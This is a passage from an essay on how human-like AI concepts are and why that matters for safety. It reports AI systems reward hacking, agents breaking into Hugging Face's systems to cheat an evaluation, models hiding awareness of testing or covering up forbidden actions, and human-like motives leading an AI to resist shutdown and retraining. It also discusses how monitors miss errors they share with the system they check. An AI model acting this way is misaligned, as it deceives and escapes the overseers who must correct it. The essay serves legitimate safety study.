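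The setting is very artificial. The actions are sentences with no consequences, and the program can't deceive anyone or find a loophole. Each action has one fixed score, the average of ratings from 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States. When Wynn and colleagues had nine chatbots choose the actions, most averaged less than one bad choice, and the correlation between representational alignment and score fell to 0.1. The chatbots' earlier training had probably already taught them what people approve of, which left little for this task to measure.

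### Human-likeness or extra information

Peterson and colleagues trained networks on their CIFAR-10H judgements, replacing each picture's single label with the share of people who gave each answer, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". These networks performed better than networks trained on single labels, both on test pictures that were increasingly unlike the training set and under adversarial attacks.

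The gain from people's graded labels could come from the network learning to see as people do. But graded labels from any source also carry more information than single labels and discourage a network from being certain about everything. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs graded labels that don't describe how people see each particular picture.

*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) includes such controls. In November 2026, Hou trained four small models that take both images and text on mostly distorted pictures in 16 categories, from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison of people and networks. One version of each model learned from people's answers, including wrong ones, and another from the correct labels. Hou repeated the training with three random seeds and three held-out kinds of picture, giving 36 comparisons.

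Models trained on human answers were better at predicting what people would say about the held-out pictures than models trained on correct labels. The advantage was clear in 31 or 32 of the 36 comparisons, depending on the rule for choosing when to stop training. But under one of those rules, training on correct labels gave clearly higher accuracy in 22 comparisons, while training on human answers did so in only two. This is a trade-off because a model that learns from human answers also learns people's mistakes, such as calling a blurred bear a dog, as some people do.

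Hou then tested the models on ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with different people, pictures and procedures. Models trained on correct labels predicted people's answers better overall in 27 to 29 of the comparisons, and models trained on human answers were never clearly better. But when a person made a mistake, the models trained on human answers gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. They did worse overall mainly because they were worse at predicting whether people would be right.

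For two of the models, Hou also tried three other kinds of graded label. Each row of the table covers 18 comparisons of how well the models predicted people's answers.

| Alternative to people's answers for each picture | Held-out pictures | Separate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average human answers for the whole class | Picture's own answers better in 17, 1 unclear | Class average better in 18 |
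| Graded labels from models trained on correct labels | Picture's own answers better in 18 | Models' labels better in 14, 4 unclear |
| Human answers to another picture of the same class and distortion | Picture's own answers better in 18 | Picture's own answers better in 2, swapped answers in 9, 7 unclear |

On the held-out pictures, the answers to each picture added something the alternatives lacked, so graded labels alone can't explain the benefit. In the separate experiment, the average answers for a class were more useful than the answers to each picture. One likely reason is that the original data contain fewer than five answers per picture, so the answers to any one picture depend partly on who happened to see it. Averaging over a class reduces this noise. People's general tendency to mistake bears for dogs may also carry over to a new experiment better than their reactions to particular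 distorted bears.

### More human-like without human labels

Researchers can also make models more human-like without any human judgements beyond the usual labels. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this by changing only the training objective. A discriminative model learns which label goes with an image, and a generative model learns which images are likely. Earlier comparisons of the two usually included other differences, such as the small inputs that explained much of Imagen's human-like behaviour.

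The researchers used a network whose class scores serve both purposes. If $f(x)_y$ is the score for class $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)_y}}{\sum_k e^{f(x)_k}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{f(x)_k}.$$

The training objective weighted making real images probable by $\alpha$ and predicting their labels by $1-\alpha$, once the two were on a similar scale. The team trained 11 networks with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In all six tests comparing the networks with people, an intermediate $\alpha$ gave the best match. The best value was about 0.3 for which parts of a picture matter, 0.8 for how uncertain people are about CIFAR-10 pictures, and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the rest.

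The purely generative network ($\alpha = 1$) never learns from labels, so it was bound to do badly on tests that require naming an object. Shape bias kept rising with $\alpha$, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks, and the researchers left the purely generative network out of one analysis because its shape bias scores were unreliable. It is more informative that adding some generative training improved on a purely discriminative network in all six tests. For judgements of how glossy a surface looks, an equal mixture matched people best, and the purely discriminative network matched them better than the purely generative one when the design was held fixed. This overturned an earlier conclusion that generative training was better for gloss.

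A model can therefore develop human-like uncertainty without being trained on human uncertainty. But no value of $\alpha$ was best on every test, so a developer who wants a more human-like model has to decide which kind of human-likeness matters for the task.

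## When safety calls for human-likeness

In a small experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a program was better at choosing actions people approve of when it judged similarity as people do. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a powerful system can't be safe unless its concepts are close to ours.

### Why a small gap in a concept could matter

A system can follow an instruction such as "don't hurt anyone" only by using its own representation of harm. If it groups events differently from us, its category of harm may leave out things that we would call harm. Testing might never reveal this, because its category and ours can agree on every case tested.

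The danger grows when the system searches for plans. A classifier labels the inputs it is given, but a planner looks for the option with the highest score, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong. In an essay on adversarial examples, Zack M. Davis (2024) warns that a function can be correct on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

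Suppose, for example, that one plan in a billion is excellent, and one in a million is harmful but gets an excellent score by mistake. The scoring function is wrong about only one plan in a million, so someone who checks 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of finding no mistakes. But a search that keeps only the plans with excellent scores will collect about a thousand harmful plans for every excellent one.

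Earlier writers worried more about leaving something out. Davis recounts an example in which a powerful agent values experience but has nothing like boredom, so it fills the universe with copies of its single favourite experience. Modern training makes this kind of omission less likely. Davis credits Katja Grace with observing that image generators easily produce realistic faces, including nostrils that no programmer told them to add. But a concept learned from examples can have all the familiar parts and still go wrong on cases far from those examples.

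### Yudkowsky and Christiano on "squiggles"

One of the main disagreements between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was whether training can remove such gaps. Davis quotes their 2018 exchange.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. He meant inputs that look typical of the training data but make the system depart from the labels we intended. He predicted that when people came to build human-level AI with machine learning, no competitive method would be free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also worried that an optimiser strong enough to reproduce human-like thinking from labelled examples might not be neutral,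 whereas we can assume gradient descent is.

Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every small variation of a natural image than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

In the same discussion, Christiano distinguished ordinary failures from intolerable ones. If the inputs change and a model does worse, developers can retrain it on the new inputs. Retraining doesn't help if the model's first serious mistake is to dismantle the system meant to correct it. For such cases he wanted methods that improve a model's worst behaviour, and he didn't claim that ordinary training would do this.

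Davis sees evidence for Christiano's side in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, where changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network also changed what people saw. If a network's remaining weak points are also weak points of human vision, they are not the kind of squiggle Yudkowsky described. Davis disclaims expertise and calls the result only a clue that removing the squiggles may be feasible.

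Other results are less encouraging. When Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which robust networks disagreed, none of the networks stood out as dividing the classes the way people do. The Go program KataGo is probably a better test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because after nine rounds of attack and defence, new attackers searching for its mistakes could still beat it, though less often. A shortage of labelled data can't explain the failure, because the rules of Go label every finished game correctly and the program can play as many games as its developers' computing budget allows.

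### Wei Dai's objections

Commenting on Davis's essay, Wei Dai questioned whether adversarial training could work at all for a system that judges plans. The difficulty is visible in the formula for adversarial training, which Davis takes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. For an image $x$ with label $y$, training looks for weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

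where $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The label $y$ stays the same after the change. That is reasonable for a photograph, because a slightly altered cat is still a cat.

For plans, the "attacker" is a powerful search over everything the system might do, so Dai sees no natural limit on the changes it could make. We also can't assume that a plan close to a good one is good. A plan to give a patient ten milligrams of a drug differs by one digit from a plan to give a hundred. The training program could ask people to label each new plan, but this would be slow and expensive. People's judgement might also have adversarial examples, and Dai cites as evidence the same experiment that encouraged Davis.

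Dai also thought that adversarial training treats symptoms. He thought networks give too much weight to fine detail and answer confidently even when the fine detail and the overall shape point to different classes. Another commenter replied that this is not true of large models and pointed to ViT-22B, which has a shape bias of 87%. Dai suspected that developers had deliberately worked on shape bias while making models larger, in which case scale alone might not explain the result. He also worried that if the first very powerful systems learn the wrong values, a fix that could have come ten years later may not help much.

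The commenter expected models and people to become more alike as both got better at approximating the same ideal reasoning. Dai asked whether that would hold for unfamiliar inputs, or only for ones like the training data. The commenter answered that neither human vision nor a network handles truly unfamiliar inputs well, and that people manage by experimenting, reflecting and telling each other what they find. If that is right, a system that matched the human decision boundary would also need to investigate new situations in a similar way to people before it could handle them as people do.

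Another commenter doubted that most categories we care about have smooth boundaries. A tiny change to a business plan might turn a success into a failure, and then no classifier could be robust near that point. The reply was that a jagged boundary still exists, so a model could in principle learn it. But with Christiano's approach, the network would need more capacity and data to follow a jagged boundary than a smooth one.

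### Whether a safe system needs human concepts

A related debate in 2018 concerned corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. One participant argued that a system must generalise as people do to be safe at sufficiently open-ended tasks, because otherwise a well-meant mistake would eventually be catastrophic. To generalise that way, the participant argued, it must learn human representations. The participant exempted narrow tasks such as playing Go, proving theorems and much of engineering.

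The participant's example was an awkward friend who reads clever replies from slips of paper on a date. It is easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them so that he also avoids similar mistakes. Someone without the right concepts may learn only not to bring slips of paper.

Christiano accepted that people have a lot of implicit knowledge like this, but he didn't think a system needed human representations to be safe. He distinguished doing a task well from avoiding active harm. Developers can train a system to do well in the situations it meets. In new situations it may be clumsy, as long as it doesn't do anything disastrous. He thought subtle, well-meant errors were rarely catastrophic. Avoiding the exceptions he could think of, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war, didn't seem to especially require human-like generalisation.

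A system might not need an explicit concept of the thing that keeps it safe. Christiano compared this to building an object that the wind will push. The object needs no definition of wind, and its designer needs to know only enough about wind to make a sail. The comparison is persuasive for properties that engineers can test. But wind blows on every sail in much the same way, while a clever system may encounter its safeguards in situations that no designer has studied.

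Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that if we let a system pursue long-term goals without limit, even a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. But he thinks we should build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error.

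Carlsmith's reason is that the motives that matter most for safety apply to actions rather than distant outcomes. A system that is reluctant to deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer doesn't have to know what the best possible future looks like. The basis for its reluctance could be quite unlike a human's, provided that the reluctance works on every dangerous input the system actually receives. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use, even outside their training data, despite being vulnerable to adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people.

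The comparison with image classifiers works best where nobody is searching for mistakes. The photographs a classifier processes in ordinary use weren't chosen to fool it, whereas an agent pursuing a task has a reason to look for gaps in any constraint that forbids the quickest method. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which he calls "nearest unblocked strategy". He also concedes that unhuman motives make it harder for people to predict a system's behaviour in new cases. Human-likeness would therefore be valuable even if safety didn't strictly depend on it, because people would have a better idea of what to test.

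### Having a concept, predicting a judgement and acting on it

A system could be unsafe even if it had exactly our concepts. Suppose a model represents which answers are true and, separately, which answers raters will accept. The two agree whenever the raters are right. If 80% of raters would accept a persuasive but false answer, a model that chooses answers for their likely approval will give it, while one that chooses them for their truth will not. Training on the ratings favours the model that chooses for approval, because predicting human judgement well includes predicting our mistakes.

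A model can also predict human judgements without having the concept behind them. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, a model can predict some of their ratings from tone alone, without representing whether the answers are true. Its answers would look human-like until someone tested it on confidently worded nonsense.

A model can understand a concept such as honesty without caring about it or acting on it. Carlsmith points out that language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" early on, from the human writing in their training data. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. Since models already have human concepts when developers start to shape their motives, the motives are more likely to involve them.

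Reward hacking, where a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended, provides some evidence of this separation. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI, reports a clear signal inside models that accompanies this behaviour. The company built detectors that read the signal while the model is running. The signal shows that the model contains information about the cheating. It doesn't show that the model regards cheating as wrong, and evidently it doesn't stop the model from cheating.

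Goodfire's main example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. People can easily understand that goal, which fits Carlsmith's earlier observation that AI systems mostly misbehaved for recognisable reasons, such as finishing the task, rather than to pursue alien goals. More human-like concepts would probably not have prevented the break-in.

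### Whether good concepts converge

We might not have to teach a system our concepts if any capable system would find them anyway. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis proposes that the world can be summarised in certain natural ways, which most minds will discover. Let $X$ be all the details of some part of the world, and $Y$ the things far away from it that we might want to predict. A summary $f(X)$ keeps everything relevant if

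$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

A gas is the standard example. Each molecule's position affects its neighbours, but hardly any of that detail matters across the room, where temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions. On this view, a good summary depends on how the world is structured, so people and machines should arrive at it independently. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about trained networks.

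Whether such summaries are discrete matters for safety. If there are only a few good ones, with nothing useful in between, a system whose concept is close to ours probably has exactly ours. If concepts can vary continuously, a system's concept could differ very slightly from ours, and a strong search might find the difference. Critics of the discrete view argue that there is no point on a rosebush's stem where the rose ends.

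The usual answer, which is sensible, compares concepts to clusters of data. A cluster can have a precise centre and spread even when it is unclear whether a particular point belongs to it. People and a model could therefore share the concept of a rose but have different decision boundaries, and so disagree about whether a piece of stem counts as one. A planner that searches for extreme options may choose one of these unclear cases.

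Human values may be harder for an AI to learn than a concept such as "rose". An AI that models people will probably represent their preferences in some form, but it will have learned those preferences from ordinary situations. They may be a poor guide to what people would want in a world that the AI has changed beyond recognition. Human values may also be just a long list of habits and biases, with no short summary.

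Experiments on images give the hypothesis partial support. Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels no longer learned most of the useful but fragile patterns in photographs, as one would expect if these patterns were not natural summaries. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions most vision models share best predict human choices, although the models also kept many dimensions of their own.

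### Clearer concepts, then alien ones

Chris Olah, who has led much of the research on what happens inside neural networks, suggested that convergence with human concepts might be temporary. Evan Hubinger (2019) gives his own interpretation of this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written after long discussions with Olah. Very simple models are easy to understand because each number in them has a clear role. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. For example, Olah had found that the image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

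He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Hubinger thinks these later concepts may be hard to understand only for people working unaided, and that people with AI assistance might still understand the models.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) offers newer evidence for the first half of the conjecture. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

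But this evidence also casts doubt on Olah's explanation. The improved version of InceptionV1 had clearer concepts than the original, even though it was no larger and used the same training data. Cammarata blames the earlier confusion on design problems and weak tools. He rejects superposition as the explanation, at least for this network, which puts him at odds with researchers who also use superposition to explain adversarial examples. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a neuron that people can interpret may still respond to things that people wouldn't use to make the same decision.

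AlphaZero is a useful case for the second half of the conjecture. Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in it that were absent from human games, as Olah would predict, but grandmasters seemed able to learn some of them. A concept can therefore be alien in the sense that nobody has thought of it, yet still be something humans can understand. However, chess is a narrow domain with a clear measure of success, and concepts about biology or politics might be much harder to teach.

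### What interpretability delivers now

Olah hoped that researchers would eventually translate a whole network into something like readable computer code. Human-likeness would then matter less, because people could check a system's concepts directly instead of hoping that they resembled ours. That hasn't happened so far, and a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

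The change is partly a response to the models' abilities and behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what matters. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing at the time. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

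Turning a model's internal activity into text has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from the model's internal activity and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. The pair is rewarded for close reproductions, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

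In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use ordinary words with meanings that only they share.

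Because the method describes everything in human language, it might replace a concept that people have no word for, such as one of Olah's alien concepts, with the nearest familiar one. The numbers would then be harder to reproduce, which is a warning sign, but someone who read only the text would have no reason to be suspicious. Even so, Lindsey sees a growing need to develop, test and use monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

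### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Human-like concepts make a system easier to instruct and perhaps easier to understand, but human-like errors make its answers harder to check. A reviewer, whether a person or a second model, will miss any error that the system and the reviewer both make.

Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time, and people look again whenever their answers differ. If the errors are unrelated, both systems are wrong in 1% of cases. If the systems make all their errors on the same cases, both are wrong in 10%, and the second system adds nothing. Between these extremes, if each is wrong a share $p$ of the time and their error consistency is $\kappa$, the share of cases where both are wrong is

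$$p^2 + \kappa\,p(1-p).$$

| Error consistency | Cases where both are wrong | Share of the first system's errors that the second also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If there are more than two possible answers, the two systems may give different wrong ones, so people will notice some of the cases where both are wrong. A less accurate checker can be more useful if its errors are independent of the first system's. If such a checker is wrong 15% of the time, both systems are wrong in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the more accurate checker with an error consistency of 0.3. But it also raises more false alarms, because it disagrees with the first system in 22% of cases instead of 12.6%.

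Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this trade-off with people and image classifiers. Their method combines a person's label and stated confidence with a network's scores. A person and a network together could do better than two people or two networks, even when one partner was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy was not too large. How large the gap could be depended on how strongly the partners' confidence was correlated. A network that copied people more closely could therefore become a worse partner for them without becoming less accurate.

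In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which is worrying because language models increasingly check each other. Their measure of similarity is like error consistency, but it uses the probabilities that models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, much of the benefit came from differences in what the two knew.

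Using models from different developers may not solve this. Davis thought it unlikely that programs written hastily by different people would contain the same bug, but a commenter replied that people who solve the same programming puzzles often make the same mistake. Developers who use similar data and training methods could easily produce models that fail in the same way.

People may still be useful checkers because they and models make somewhat different errors. On Xu and colleagues' distorted images, people shared more errors with each other than with any model overall. People could become less useful as checkers, since models trained on more data have tended to make more human-like errors. Adversarial training has a similar drawback because, although it removes many attacks that would fool only a network, some of the remaining attacks can also fool the person checking for them.

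Imitating people also means imitating their faults. The models that Hou trained on people's answers learned to repeat some of the mistakes in them. A model that learned human motives might acquire worse faults than mislabelling animals. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or having their values changed by force. These attitudes are reasonable in a person, but they would make an AI system resist shutdown and retraining.

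### Which likeness matters for which task

When human judgement determines the right answer, as when a system interprets a user's request, the system should give the answer people would give. It should also recognise when people would disagree, so that it can ask the user instead of assuming the majority's interpretation. It doesn't need to reach its answers the way people do, or copy the mistakes a tired reader would make.

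Making errors similar to people's is useful mainly when the task is to predict people. A self-driving car should predict that another driver will overlook a cyclist in the dark, and a designer may want to know which warning label customers will misread. Even then, the system needs to model human errors without making them itself, so the car should still detect the cyclist.

When the task is to judge a fact from evidence, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, accuracy matters most. A hospital that wants a second opinion should prefer a system whose mistakes differ from its doctors', provided the doctors have some way to settle disagreements with it. Shared concepts can help, because a doctor can examine a reason like "fluid at the base of the left lung" but can do little with an unexplained score.

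A program that searches for proofs does not need to work the way a human mathematician does if a reliable checker examines every step. An unfamiliar method may even be an advantage if it finds proofs that people have missed.

Open-ended work is the hardest case, because no one can list in advance everything the system might do. An assistant that runs a company's computer systems for a month needs concepts such as "permission", "private" and "harm" that match ours well enough in the situations it will create. How closely they must match depends on how hard the assistant searches for ways to finish its tasks, and on whether anyone can stop it after a mistake. Developers should want the monitor that watches this assistant to have the same concepts but make different errors, which may be difficult if both are trained on the same data.
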